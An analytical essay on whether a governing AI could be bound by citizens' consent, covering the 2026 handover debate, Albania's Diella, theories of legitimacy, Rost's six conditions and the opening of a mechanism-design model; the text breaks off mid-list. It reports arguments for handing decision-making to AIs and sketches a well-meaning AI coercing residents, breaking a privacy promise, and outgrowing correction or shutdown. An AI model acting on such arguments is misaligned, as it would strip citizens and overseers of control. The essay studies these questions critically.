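# How a governing AI could be bound by its citizens' consent

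## What is a governing AI, and who wants one?

A governing AI is an AI system whose decisions on public matters bind citizens, who must pay the charges it sets and obey its rulings as they would a minister's or a court's. No country has one today, but the idea has moved from science fiction into public argument because several companies expect to build systems more capable than any human official. In 2026 writers, researchers and executives began to argue openly over whether societies should let such systems make their most important decisions. Both sides call this a *handover* or handoff, meaning that people deliberately give AI systems this power rather than lose it by accident or by force. The debate involves old questions about what gives anyone the right to rule, as well as a branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not.

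### Four jobs for an AI in government

"Government by AI" covers jobs that carry very different amounts of power. Suppose a city wants less traffic in its centre and is considering charging drivers to enter.

An AI *adviser* forecasts what a charge would do to traffic, air quality and trade. The council reads the forecast, votes, and answers for its vote at the next election. The council can ignore the AI without giving a reason.

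An AI *operator* runs a rule that people chose. The council decides that traffic in the centre must keep moving at 20 kilometres an hour, caps the charge at 8 euros and exempts ambulances. The AI then sets the price each morning. A driver who must pay 6.40 euros on a Tuesday is bound by the AI's decision, but the aim, the cap and the exemption came from people she can vote out.

An AI *guardian* of a constitution enforces limits on what the council may do, such as every resident's right to reach a hospital at a cost she can afford. It can strike down a charge that breaches those limits, much as a constitutional court would. It can only block decisions, so it sets no prices itself. Its rulings are final even against an elected majority, and winning the next council election does not remove this power.

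An AI *ruler* decides whether the city should have a charge at all, whether quiet streets matter more than the shopkeepers' takings, and where the money goes. It decides for itself how to balance those aims.

The adviser falls outside the definition of a governing AI and the other three fall inside it, but the boundaries are blurry. If a council has followed two hundred recommendations in a row and no longer employs anyone able to check them, its AI is an adviser in name only. An operator told to set "whatever charge is best for the city" has a ruler's discretion. A guardian that must decide what a resident "can afford" makes policy when it interprets that phrase. The job title therefore matters less than who picks the aim and whether anyone could still overturn the decision in practice.

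### The concepts behind the dispute

People often confuse two meanings of *legitimacy*. Normative legitimacy is the right to rule, which a government may lack even when everyone obeys it. Sociological legitimacy is the belief among the governed that their ruler has that right. An AI that was very good at persuasion could convince people that it had the right to rule when it didn't.

*Coercion* means getting someone to comply by threatening to make her worse off than a baseline she is entitled to. Whether a fine for unpaid charges coerces the driver therefore depends partly on whether she had a right to drive into the centre for free. *Domination* means being subject to someone who could interfere with you at will, even if he never threatens you or interferes. A resident is therefore dominated if the AI could triple her charge tomorrow for no reason.

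To serve citizens, a governing AI has to find out what they want. Economists call this *preference elicitation*, and there are three ways to do it: ask people, watch what they do, or let them choose. The city could survey its drivers, study the toll records, or offer everyone a choice between paying the charge and taking a free bus pass.

A *mechanism* is a rule that fixes what citizens may report and which outcome and payments follow. Elections and auctions are both mechanisms. Treating a procedure as a mechanism is useful because we have to specify all of it in advance, including what a citizen gains by lying.

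*Commitment* is people's ability to bind themselves now to follow a rule later, even when breaking it would benefit them. A council that promises to spend the revenue on buses has more commitment if it writes the promise into a contract with the bus company than if it only makes the promise in a speech.

### The case for handing over

The most explicit defence of handover in 2026 was *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, written in June by a pseudonymous philosophy blogger who was a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026). It argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. The blogger reasons that humans did not evolve to be good, while developers can build AIs with moral aims in mind. He adds that a world with superintelligence (AI far more capable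 than people at nearly everything) will produce hard decisions faster than any parliament can make them. He wants power to go to AIs that reflect on ethics and revise their values, and he is as worried about AIs that lock in this century's moral beliefs as about AIs that chase profit.

He does not want this now. Before a society hands over most critical decisions, he asks for:

- strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden plans of their own, from their conduct when they had the chance to misbehave or from inspection of their inner workings;
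- aptitude for philosophy, which professional philosophers could help to judge;
- willingness to change their values in response to new evidence;
- preferences stable enough that only good reasons move them, which he thinks present models lack;
- intelligence equal to the decisions in question, and immense superiority before they take over most of them;
- a record of good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and then a period in which people make the high-stakes ones mostly in consultation with AI.

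Every item on this list tests the AI, and none requires that the governed agree to the handover or be able to reverse it. The willingness to change concerns the AI's values, not how long it governs. Bentham's Bulldog compares handover to representative democracy, in which voters also give power away, but the comparison leaves out the next election, when voters can take that power back.

The omission follows from his argument. He guesses that a future which people run without any guiding moral plan would have less than a tenth of the value of one built on a compromise between reasonable moral theories, and that the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. By his guesses, human control would lose over 99 per cent of the possible value. He also expects that people who learned of a moral duty to create an enormous population with lives barely worth living would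 refuse to do it. If so, reflective AIs appeal to him partly because they might act where citizens would refuse, and requiring consent would prevent that. He does concede that the AIs' rule could be limited by territory, with humans keeping control of nearby resources and leaving distant regions of space to the AIs.

Handover also has more cautious defenders, who reject *successionism*, the view that AIs should replace humans even at the expense of human interests. They argue that people may serve their own interests best by putting well-meaning AIs in charge. They see the state as a supplier of public order, coordination and redistribution, and think that citizens who would happily let machines do every other kind of service work need a reason to keep humans in the legislature. A mild proposal keeps elected humans in office and gives the army AIs that are loyal to democracy itself, so that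 no president could use them for a coup. A bolder one would amend the constitution so that an AI could run for president. Another would give every citizen an AI delegate, a model trained on her views that votes and bargains for her unless she steps in.

An AI president would be a ruler in the sense above, but voters would choose it, which answers the complaint that nobody asked them. It is still unclear how free their choice would be and whether they could dismiss the president four years later. The same defenders expect future campaigns to run on propaganda optimised by AI, and a candidate cleverer than its rivals might also be the best propagandist.

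### The case against, and who makes it

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI policy, gave the opposing side its slogan when he attacked his industry's "silent consensus" in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026. He meant the assumption that AI will take over more and more of the running of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share the assumption because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on OpenAI's website in November, with a note that the views were his own.

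Ball's alternative is what he calls human chauvinism, the view that people are justified in continuing to run this civilisation because they built it. The fullest account of his remedies comes from a hostile review in The Harvard Salient, a student magazine, so it deserves some caution. According to the reviewer, Ball would stop companies from building the most dangerous kinds of system, restrict knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry, using agreements and incentives more than direct regulation to avoid driving the work underground. The reviewer objects that this replaces rule by AI with rule by a small human monopoly. The objection is fair, because keeping humans in control doesn't settle which humans would rule or whether citizens could remove them.

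A month later, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, for the news site Axios, that many people at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, think humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Her evidence varied in quality. The claim about staff opinion came from unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. A slide several years old, disclosed in litigation, described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She also cited public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including his statement in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

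"Some decision-making power" could mean an AI that runs the traffic lights or one that rules the country, and Amodei's reply the same day relied on the difference. In a post on X, quoted at length in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". He compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since antiquity that it decides faster and better than democracy. He doubts they are right, but argues that even if they were, a people should not trade away legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency or security, and he holds that the same goes for rule by AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he distinguished governance, which he would keep human, from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he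 often favours letting AI do the whole job. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher at Anthropic, has also disavowed the silent consensus.

Amodei and Bentham's Bulldog therefore really do disagree about whether making better decisions can give someone the right to rule. Amodei holds that it cannot, while Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that the quality of decisions is what counts. Political philosophers argued over this question long before there were computers.

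Amodei's distinction between automating tasks and governing is harder to maintain than his post suggests. Mills recalls that in a 2024 essay Amodei sketched one possible economy in which AI systems hand out resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on principles derived from human values. Dividing up a society's income is a public matter. The sketch allows for an AI that applies principles set by citizens, which would be an operator, or one that works out the principles itself, which would be a ruler. The agency report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, points out that his post did not address such earlier remarks. It adds that, by the company's account, Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September. That is automation of tasks, but Amodei concedes that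 the development of new AI by AI may need limits because it could outpace human control. By taking over enough tasks, AI can gain power that nobody voted to give it.

Some readers did not believe Amodei when he disavowed handover. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Williams repeats the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community favours handover, and adds that the general public strongly dislikes it. The percentage is weak evidence because it is one commentator's estimate, reported second-hand.

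The executives debating this have commercial interests at stake, so their statements are better evidence of what they think the public wants to hear than of what their companies will do. In November, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both spoke against giving up human control. Altman said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all say over their future was a terrible sales pitch. Both compete with Anthropic, which had gone public the week before Amodei's reply. According to Mills, Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human agency while changing nothing in their products.

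Some people who also dislike handover give its opponents a more troubling reply, which is that nobody has described a stable alternative. Humans might keep control of superintelligent systems by having trusted AIs monitor the others, but that works only while the monitors stay ahead. Keeping them ahead requires a cap on the pace of progress, and no one has a good way to set or enforce one. Without a cap, whoever gives machines more authority tends to beat whoever gives them less. These critics conclude that the only dependable way to avoid handover is not to build superintelligence. Their conclusion is based on the plans proposed so far, and a better plan would refute it. But if it is even partly right, opponents of handover should care about its terms, since they may have to live under them.

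### How far practice has gone

Albania came closest to giving an AI a government post, at least in its announcements. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a system named Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, and promised it would rid tenders of corruption. Diella had begun earlier that year as a virtual assistant that helped people get documents on the government's website.

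Albania's constitution reserves ministerial office for people who are eligible to sit in parliament, which a computer program is not. The president's decree therefore made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so legally a human politician holds the post and the software is his tool. Rama said that decisions on tenders would move from the ministries to Diella step by step, but his government did not explain at the time what human oversight there would be. In October 2025 he announced 83 more assistants, one for each member of parliament from his party, to do the work of an adviser or secretary by taking notes and briefing members on sessions they had missed.

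Even if Diella came to award every contract in the country, it would be an operator, because it would apply procurement criteria that people had written. The case does show how easily a government can use the prestige of an impartial machine, since Rama could claim the benefits of an incorruptible minister before anyone could check how Diella would decide.

### Why a well-meaning AI still needs limits

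Much of the public fear of AI is about systems that deceive their makers or pursue their own aims. We assume from here on that this problem is largely solved and that the AI at least tries to carry out its mandate. Limits on the AI might then seem unnecessary, if only rulers who can't be trusted need them.

Suppose the city's AI has a mandate to give residents the traffic policy they want. Shopkeepers want no charge, families beside the main road want a high one, and nurses on night shifts want an exemption. However hard it tries, the AI can't find a policy that gives all of them what they want. Somebody has to decide how much each group's wishes count, and if the mandate doesn't specify this, the AI will decide.

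The AI also doesn't know at the outset what each resident wants, or how badly. If it compensates people whom the charge hurts, more people will claim to be hurt. It can press harder for the truth, but then its good intentions start to work against the citizen. An AI convinced that the charge will make everyone healthier has a motive to word its survey so that people say yes, and to make life difficult for those who refuse. A ruler devoted to its citizens may therefore coerce them whenever it is sure it is right, much as a selfish ruler does when it stands to benefit.

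The residents cannot see the AI's motives. They know it could single any of them out, and they have to trust it not to, so it still dominates them even if its goodwill is real.

Caring about the public good can also make an AI's promises harder to trust. Suppose the AI offers poorer residents a discount, asks everyone about their income, and promises to use the answers for nothing else. A year later it notices that the answers would expose some tax cheats, and that the recovered money would pay for a clinic. An AI indifferent to the public good might keep the promise, but one that cares about the clinic has a reason to break it. Residents who foresee this will misstate their incomes from the start, and the discount will go to the wrong people.

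## Can an agent far more capable than its citizens rule legitimately?

An AI could mean well, decide better than any council, and still have no right to anyone's obedience. The theory of authority most favourable to such an AI is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *service conception*. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. He answers that someone has authority over you when you would better do what you already have reason to do by obeying her than by following your own judgement. On this view, her directives then bind you, and you should follow them without reconsidering the matter each time.

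Suppose a driver wants clean air outside her children's school and wants to reach work on time. She can't work out how her 8:10 trip interacts with forty thousand others, but the city's AI can calculate this. If the AI sets a road charge that leads her to drive at 7:40 instead, and this serves both aims better than the time she would have chosen herself, then on Raz's view the AI has authority over her in this matter, even if she could never reproduce its calculations.

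Instrumentalists judge institutions by their results for everyone rather than by each subject's own reasons. They hold that institutions are legitimate to the extent that they produce just outcomes, so they think voting is worth keeping only as long as it helps produce such outcomes.

Defenders of handover draw on both ideas. Those who see the state as a supplier of order and redistribution are close to Raz. Bentham's Bulldog argues mainly from results. He points out that societies don't let children vote, and that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer need a say in which treatments researchers develop. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rough estimate that digital minds could outnumber humans a quadrillion to one, and infers that wise AIs could benefit billions of beings for every human who lost her say. He also argues, in Raz's manner, that people have reason to pursue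 whatever they would want after ideal reflection, just as someone about to drink poison has reason to put the glass down whether or not she knows what is in it. An AI that reflects better than they do could tell them what they would want.

The cancer example supports less than he needs. A researcher who develops a treatment can't make anyone take it, so her expertise makes her only an adviser. Children grow up and get the vote, but people would never outgrow the AI. The number of digital minds gives a reason to override the governed for the sake of others, who may never exist, but no reason to think the governed would benefit.

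Some evidence suggests that people value a say mainly for what it gets them. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment he ran with colleagues. Participants earned money by tedious work and owed 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. By default a random draw picked the recipient, but participants could pay for a system that gave them some influence. The more influence a system gave them, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. Most also believed, correctly, that other people would choose recipients they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that they were buying influence to send the money where they wanted it. Most participants were students, and the stakes were small. Even if Engel is right, the result gives only limited support to handover, because people who treat influence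 as a tool will want to keep it until they trust the outcome without it.

Raz and the instrumentalists both need some way to establish that the AI does better. Raz requires that subjects be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Under this condition, which Placani criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, even an AI that serves its citizens perfectly has no authority over them if they cannot tell that it serves them this well. But if Raz drops the condition, citizens could owe obedience to a ruler they cannot distinguish from a fraud.

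Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that citizens might well be unable to tell. The AI's decisions change the conditions against which anyone would judge them, and a far more capable AI could foresee and shape the figures people use to judge it. If trade falls after the city brings in its charge, perhaps only the AI knows whether it would have fallen anyway. Deciding whether the figures capture what people care about may take the same superior abilities. Bentham's Bulldog faces the same circularity. Asked how anyone would know that an AI's moral conclusions are true and not just the ones it favours, he answers that people should ask the AI, once they have some assurance that it is good at philosophy.

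The reasoning isn't always circular, though, because residents can tell without an AI whether ambulances arrive or whether they can afford food. The argument from results is strongest where people can see the results for themselves, and weakest on the long-range moral questions for which Bentham's Bulldog most wants AIs in charge.

### Knowing best and being boss

As the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians lays out the argument, advocates of expert rule need to show three things: that political questions have correct answers, that some people know those answers better than others, and that this knowledge justifies giving them power. The philosopher David Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the step from knowledge to power, which he calls the *expert/boss fallacy*. He admits that if some people know what society ought to do, that looks like a strong reason to put them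 in charge. But in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Estlund holds that expertise justifies authority only if all reasonable citizens could accept the claim to expertise. Some reasonable people could doubt that economists or graduates would rule better, and he thinks their doubt defeats the claim even if the economists do know best. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory justification for authority than "because there are more of us", and that a test of general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund conceded that majorities boss people too and that some bosses are legitimate, but denied that knowing best makes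 someone a legitimate boss.

An AI might pass his test on questions of fact. If its traffic forecasts became as dependable as a calculator's sums, a citizen who denied its skill might no longer count as reasonable. That is hard to imagine for a question of values, such as whether quiet streets matter more than shopkeepers' income. Estlund's objection is therefore much more damaging to an AI ruler than to an operator whose aims the council has set.

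Jason Brennan defends rule by the well informed, but Caplan quotes him in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* as saying that it is a fallacy to think expertise is a sufficient reason for power over others. Brennan's own case starts from the claim that uninformed and irrational people should not have the vote. Everyone is uninformed compared with a superintelligence, so his principle might disqualify the whole human electorate. It still wouldn't give the AI a right to rule, because taking power from the incompetent leaves open who should have it.

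Rule by experts might not even produce better results. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, observes that different procedures can make different options feasible, so a mediocre choice among good options may be better than the experts' best choice among poor ones. For example, a city that votes on its traffic policy might find volunteers for a car-sharing scheme that no decree could produce. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise* (2016), also argues against expert rule, but without doubting the experts. He argues that experts have authority over a citizen only if following them makes up for her own weaknesses. If working out what they require of her is no easier than weighing the reasons herself, she gains nothing by obeying them. Where different citizens have reason to follow different experts, no single expert has authority over all of them. An AI far more capable than every rival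 might give all citizens reason to follow the same expert, but they would still have to recognise it as the one to follow.

An aligned superintelligence weakens Robert Dahl's objection to *guardianship*, rule by a class with superior knowledge, more than it weakens other objections. In Rost's summary, Dahl argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone can practically have, and that no group has ever shown such knowledge and virtue. An AI might be the first candidate to know enough, and the assumption that it tries to carry out its mandate partly meets the standard for virtue. Opponents of guardianship then have to explain what is wrong with it when the guardian has the required knowledge and virtue.

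### Reasons, authorship and visible equality

John Rawls offers one explanation. As Rost presents him, political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and rulers must justify how they use that power with reasons accessible to all of them. A citizen who can't follow the AI's reasons can't judge whether she could accept them.

The best reply is that Rawls's demand applies to the essentials, not to each morning's toll. A city could debate the aim, the cap and the ambulance exemption in ordinary language, then let the AI set the price by methods nobody understands. An AI operator might meet Rawls's demand this way, but an AI ruler would have more trouble, because citizens would want it to explain how it balances quiet against trade.

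In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar argues that even good decisions need explaining, because a sound justification shows only that a decision is right, not that the right body made it in the right way. He thinks you have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. An instrumentalist, who judges a government by its results, will object that this assumes the point in dispute, but has to take seriously Lazar's prediction that illegitimate power is unlikely to stay wise for long.

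In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) suggests substitutes for when a system can't explain each output: published principles on what it tries to do and what it won't do, short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and appeals that get a real response. Abiri is concerned with legitimacy in the sense of what makes people accept power, and he warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of it. The letters would satisfy Rawls only if they gave the reasons the AI actually acted on.

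For Jürgen Habermas, legitimacy depends mainly on who made the law. In Rost's account, he requires that a law be traceable to discussion among free and equal citizens. An AI that published flawless reasons in plain words would still fail this test, because citizens would be receiving the law instead of making it. Rost adds that an AI takes no part in human communication, which is hard to reconcile with systems that argue with people every day. Such a system does lack a citizen's position under the law it makes, since it doesn't breathe the city's air or pay the charge.

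Citizens could answer Habermas by writing the AI's principles themselves. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations to draft a constitution on which developers would have to train every frontier model in a jurisdiction. Abiri treats this as a thought experiment because it assumes that training can instil written principles. Even if citizens wrote the principles, the AI would still make policy by interpreting them, as any guardian of a constitution does.

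Thomas Christiano wants institutions to treat people as equals in ways those people can *recognise*. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, use a similar idea to explain why a sophisticated AI should not replace voting. A voter knows that her ballot counts once, like everyone else's, and that everyone else knows this too. Suppose instead that the city's AI read what every resident had written about the charge and worked out the policy that best fits their views. It might pick up far more than a ballot can, but a language model weighs people's words by steps that are very hard to interpret, so residents couldn't verify that it gave the night nurse's paragraph the same weight as the shopkeeper's. Revel and Pénigaud would use such tools to help a public understand itself, but would never make the results binding.

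A defender of the AI can reply that elections show citizens only that their ballots are counted equally. Money, district boundaries and control of the agenda still give some voters more influence than others, often invisibly. The defender can add that an inspector could test whether the AI treats citizens equally by swapping the names on two submissions and checking whether its policy changes. The test would provide useful evidence, but most citizens would have to take the inspector's word for the result, whereas anyone can see that a ballot counts once.

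### Whether a kind master still dominates

Philip Pettit's objection, unlike the earlier ones, depends on what the AI could do to people if it chose. He equates freedom with the absence of domination, so even a benevolent AI makes citizens unfree as long as it can interfere with them at will. In his view, the state avoids dominating its citizens only when they share control over it equally.

The standard remedy for domination by human institutions is to remove their capacity for it, by narrowing the mandate, strengthening oversight or replacing the officials. Rost thinks this remedy no longer applies when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself. That seems too quick, because a gap in intelligence becomes domination only when the more intelligent party can use it to control people through the money, force or information within its reach. A chess program can beat every human player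 and has no power over any of them. An AI that could only set a price below 8 euros, with a separate system enforcing the cap, would dominate drivers very little. Rost's conclusion depends on the further assumption that a sufficiently capable AI could get round any such barrier. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering and security that doesn't follow from Pettit's theory.

### Six conditions, tried on existing institutions first

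Rost argues that these theories all assume, without saying so, that rulers and ruled have minds of roughly the same kind and ability. He calls this assumption *cognitive comparability*. To find out what depends on it, he sets six conditions for any proposal to give an artificial agent a role in government. He applies each condition to an existing institution, and then all six to an imaginary AI.

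This AI far surpasses every human institution in most matters of government, but it holds power only within a fixed domain, such as checking compliance with treaties. National and local governments keep everything else. People can suspend or end its role, and must periodically reauthorise it. Rost also assumes that the AI tries to fulfil its mandate, so the failures he finds don't come from malice.

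Rost's example for legitimacy is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Defendants could not see how the program worked because the company claimed a trade secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and allowed the program to inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost notes that this compromise works because judges can still think for themselves.

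Central banks are an example of accountability working well. They publish minutes, their officials testify before legislatures, and politicians control appointments. If the minutes are uninformative, legislators can still question the governor or eventually replace her.

The European Commission does less well on non-domination. Parliament, the courts and the member states can all check it, yet its critics say Europeans have no effective way to contest its policies politically. The EU lets national parliaments object when they think it is doing what they could do themselves. In 2012 twelve of them challenged a draft regulation on the right to collective action, the first time objections had passed the threshold of one third of the votes. The Commission withdrew the draft but said it did so for lack of support among governments, so the case is weak evidence that the objections themselves had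 force.

The table gives Rost's verdicts on the imaginary AI.

| Condition | Existing institution | What goes wrong with the AI | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: a defensible claim to the right to rule | Sentencing software in Wisconsin | Citizens cannot follow its reasons | Structural; needs new theory |
| Accountability: openness, answers and sanctions | Central banks | All three checks weaken together | Depends on technical progress |
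| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | The Roman dictatorship, with its six-month limit | Nobody has shown how to guarantee this | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination: the governed can contest its conduct | The European Commission | Its superiority gives it uncontrolled power | Structural; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: it acts only where lower levels cannot | National parliaments' objections to EU drafts | Its success keeps widening its mandate | Structural; better institutions might fix it |
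| Resilience: government survives its failure | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Structural; better institutions might fix it |

Rost calls a failure structural if it persists however people build the AI and grows with the gap in ability between the AI and its citizens. He thinks courts that enforce the boundaries of the mandate and several AIs that check one another might remedy the failures of subsidiarity and resilience. But he thinks political philosophers would have to work out what justification and control could mean between such unequal parties before anyone could remedy the failures of legitimacy and non-domination.

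Rost's most useful argument is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would decline together under the city's AI, because every check on it depends on councillors being able to judge its performance for themselves. The checks on a central bank work independently, so a bank can be weak on openness and still answer well to the legislature. But councillors who can't follow the AI's reasoning can't tell whether its testimony is any good, so they don't know whether to dismiss the AI.

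He may overstate how tightly they are linked. Voters regularly dismiss governments they couldn't audit, sometimes just because they feel things are going badly. An expiry date works even if citizens don't understand the AI, and his own imaginary AI has to seek renewal. Checks tied to fixed dates could outlast those that need expertise, provided the AI respects them.

### When no human could follow the reasoning

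Rost's verdict on legitimacy depends on the distinction between *opacity* and *incomprehensibility*, because Rost counts only incomprehensibility as a structural failure. Reasoning is opaque when people lack access to it or lack the tools to read it. COMPAS was opaque because a company kept its workings secret, and a large neural network is opaque because researchers can so far interpret only parts of it. Better laws or better tools could fix both problems. Reasoning is incomprehensible when people could inspect every step and still not follow it, because no human mind can perform the operations involved. A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, but it isn't incomprehensible in this sense, because a diligent citizen could work through it.

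He expects a superintelligent AI to be incomprehensible because its advantage in governing would come from thoughts that humans can't have. Limiting it to thoughts they can have would remove that advantage. But finding an answer is often much harder than checking one. An AI might search millions of road-pricing schedules and return one whose merits can be explained on a page: traffic flows, the poorest drivers pay least, and the hospital route is free. So an AI could be far better than people at finding policies and still be able to justify them to people. Justifying a policy is hardest when the case for it depends on a forecast nobody can check.

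Rost concedes that if the problem turns out to be opacity, technical progress could fix the failure of legitimacy. That would leave three structural failures instead of four, and only non-domination would need new theory. Openness, one of the three parts of accountability, would also improve. Pettit's objection would remain, because a resident who understands why the AI raised her charge may still be unable to stop the increase. The distinction matters less for legitimacy in the sociological sense. Abiri separates secrecy from complexity but notes that a person who can't find out why she lost her case will find the ruling arbitrary either way.

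### Did the framework guarantee its verdict?

Rost took his conditions largely from democratic and republican theories, which assume that citizens can understand and contest their rulers, and applied them to a ruler he had defined as surpassing everyone. He recognises that a critic could call the result predetermined, but replies that the same conditions gave mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks did largely well on accountability, and sentencing software partly failed on legitimacy. He also says that each failure may expose a fault in the theory rather than in the AI, and that the purpose of the exercise is to find out which.

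The mixed results show that the conditions don't rule out everything, but that doesn't answer the critic, who objects to combining these conditions with this ruler. Rost's definition also makes the problem worse. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when it degrades the mechanisms that keep existing institutions in check, so by definition those mechanisms degrade under a radical gap. Evidence could settle the separate question of whether a particular AI would open up such a gap in a particular job. It might do so in macroeconomic policy but not in parking.

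Rost also rejects any proposal that fails even one of the six conditions, while admitting that existing institutions don't satisfy all six perfectly. Applied strictly, that standard would rule out the European Commission too. A fairer test would be whether the AI does worse than the government it would replace.

### Whether citizens could vote for it

Revel and Pénigaud think that an AI would not rule legitimately even if a large majority voted, after an honest campaign, to give it binding power. They think authorisation must be conditional and come from a community of relative equals. They ask who would be qualified to resist the judgement of an agent that people regard as superintelligent. In their view, citizens would keep deferring to it whatever it did, and would stop seeing themselves as people whose claims count in their own right.

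This is partly a prediction about how people would behave, and it could be wrong, since patients sometimes leave brilliant doctors without claiming to know more medicine. But it suggests that the power to withdraw consent later matters more than the vote at the start. Fiduciary theories of government, which compare the state to a trustee, go further. In Rost's description, the governed need not have chosen their trustee, but the trustee must act in their interest and they must be able to revoke the arrangement.

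Revel and Pénigaud also doubt that anyone could hold an AI accountable, because language models produce plausible justifications for almost anything and have no stable character that citizens could hold them to. This criticism fits the models they were writing about in 2025, but it would be weaker against a system with the stable preferences that Bentham's Bulldog requires before handover.

Before a vote can be held, someone must also decide who may vote. One of the routes to handover that Bentham's Bulldog likes best is to give AIs political rights. Digital minds could be so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions, which he considers squarely in keeping with the liberal tradition. Humans could then lose every election even though each ballot counted once, and anyone able to copy voters could choose the winner. A vote can't settle whether this electorate is the right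 one, because holding the vote requires having already decided who may take part.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, describe a more general form of this difficulty as a bootstrapping problem. A democratic procedure relies on values such as equality and inclusion, which some of the people it binds may reasonably reject. Their paper is about whether the public or experts should decide which values developers build into AI. One argument for the public is that the experts' choices would otherwise coerce users, and Steingrüber and Baum ask whether those choices coerce anyone.

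Their example is an AI assistant that refuses to buy its user meat. If she can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop herself, nobody has coerced her, any more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. If the law or common practice leaves her no other way to shop, somebody may have coerced her. In that case they would blame the people who chose the assistant's values and regard the assistant as those people's instrument. They use "coercion" broadly, for any restriction on a person's freedom to act as she wishes, so it takes a further argument to show that she also falls below a baseline she is entitled to.

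A governing AI meets their condition by design, because citizens can't switch to a rival traffic authority. Their remedy of offering several differently aligned AIs works for shopping assistants but not for setting the price of a single road. Their idea of who is to blame is also a better fit for an operator whose aims people chose than for a ruler that works out its own aims.

That still doesn't prove that only a democratic decision could justify the coercion. Steingrüber and Baum point out that people who argue from uncertainty about values also have to be fairly sure that coercion is wrong. Experts might justify it with a rule that weights rival moral theories and picks the action with the highest total score. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a similar approach for a world without moral facts, in which an AI decides as though it answered to a parliament of the theories people would hold after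 ideal reflection. That parliament is imaginary, so citizens could not vote out its members.

Asking living citizens also has a drawback. People who disagree deeply may agree on very little, perhaps only that the charge must not be cruel or arbitrary. That isn't enough to run a city's traffic, so someone has to decide the rest, and residents who never agreed to those decisions will still have to pay the charge.

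## How can the limits be written as a mechanism design problem?

A limit on a governing AI is of little use unless a court or an engineer can tell whether the AI has kept to it. They can't do this with "Respect the residents' wishes", because the residents want different things and may misreport what they want. Economists who work on *mechanism design* have spent decades making such instructions exact. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes the field as game theory in reverse, in which the designer starts with a desired result and looks for a game that produces it when players act in their own interest.

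Mechanism design grew out of a dispute about planned economies. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) recounts that Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that economists should compare institutions by how well they communicate what people across a society know and want. In 1972 Leonid Hurwicz asked why people would pass that information on truthfully. A governing AI might process far more information than any planning ministry, which would partly address Hayek's point. Hurwicz's question would remain, because a night nurse, for example, would still decide what to tell the AI about her shifts.

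### Citizens, outcomes and a rule

The model has five parts.

- *Citizens*, numbered 1 to n. Citizen i has a *type* tᵢ, which is whatever she knows about her own situation and the AI doesn't, such as what driving in at 8:10 is worth to her.
- *Outcomes*, a set X. For the city these could be "no charge", "4 euros" and "4 euros with an exemption for night shifts".
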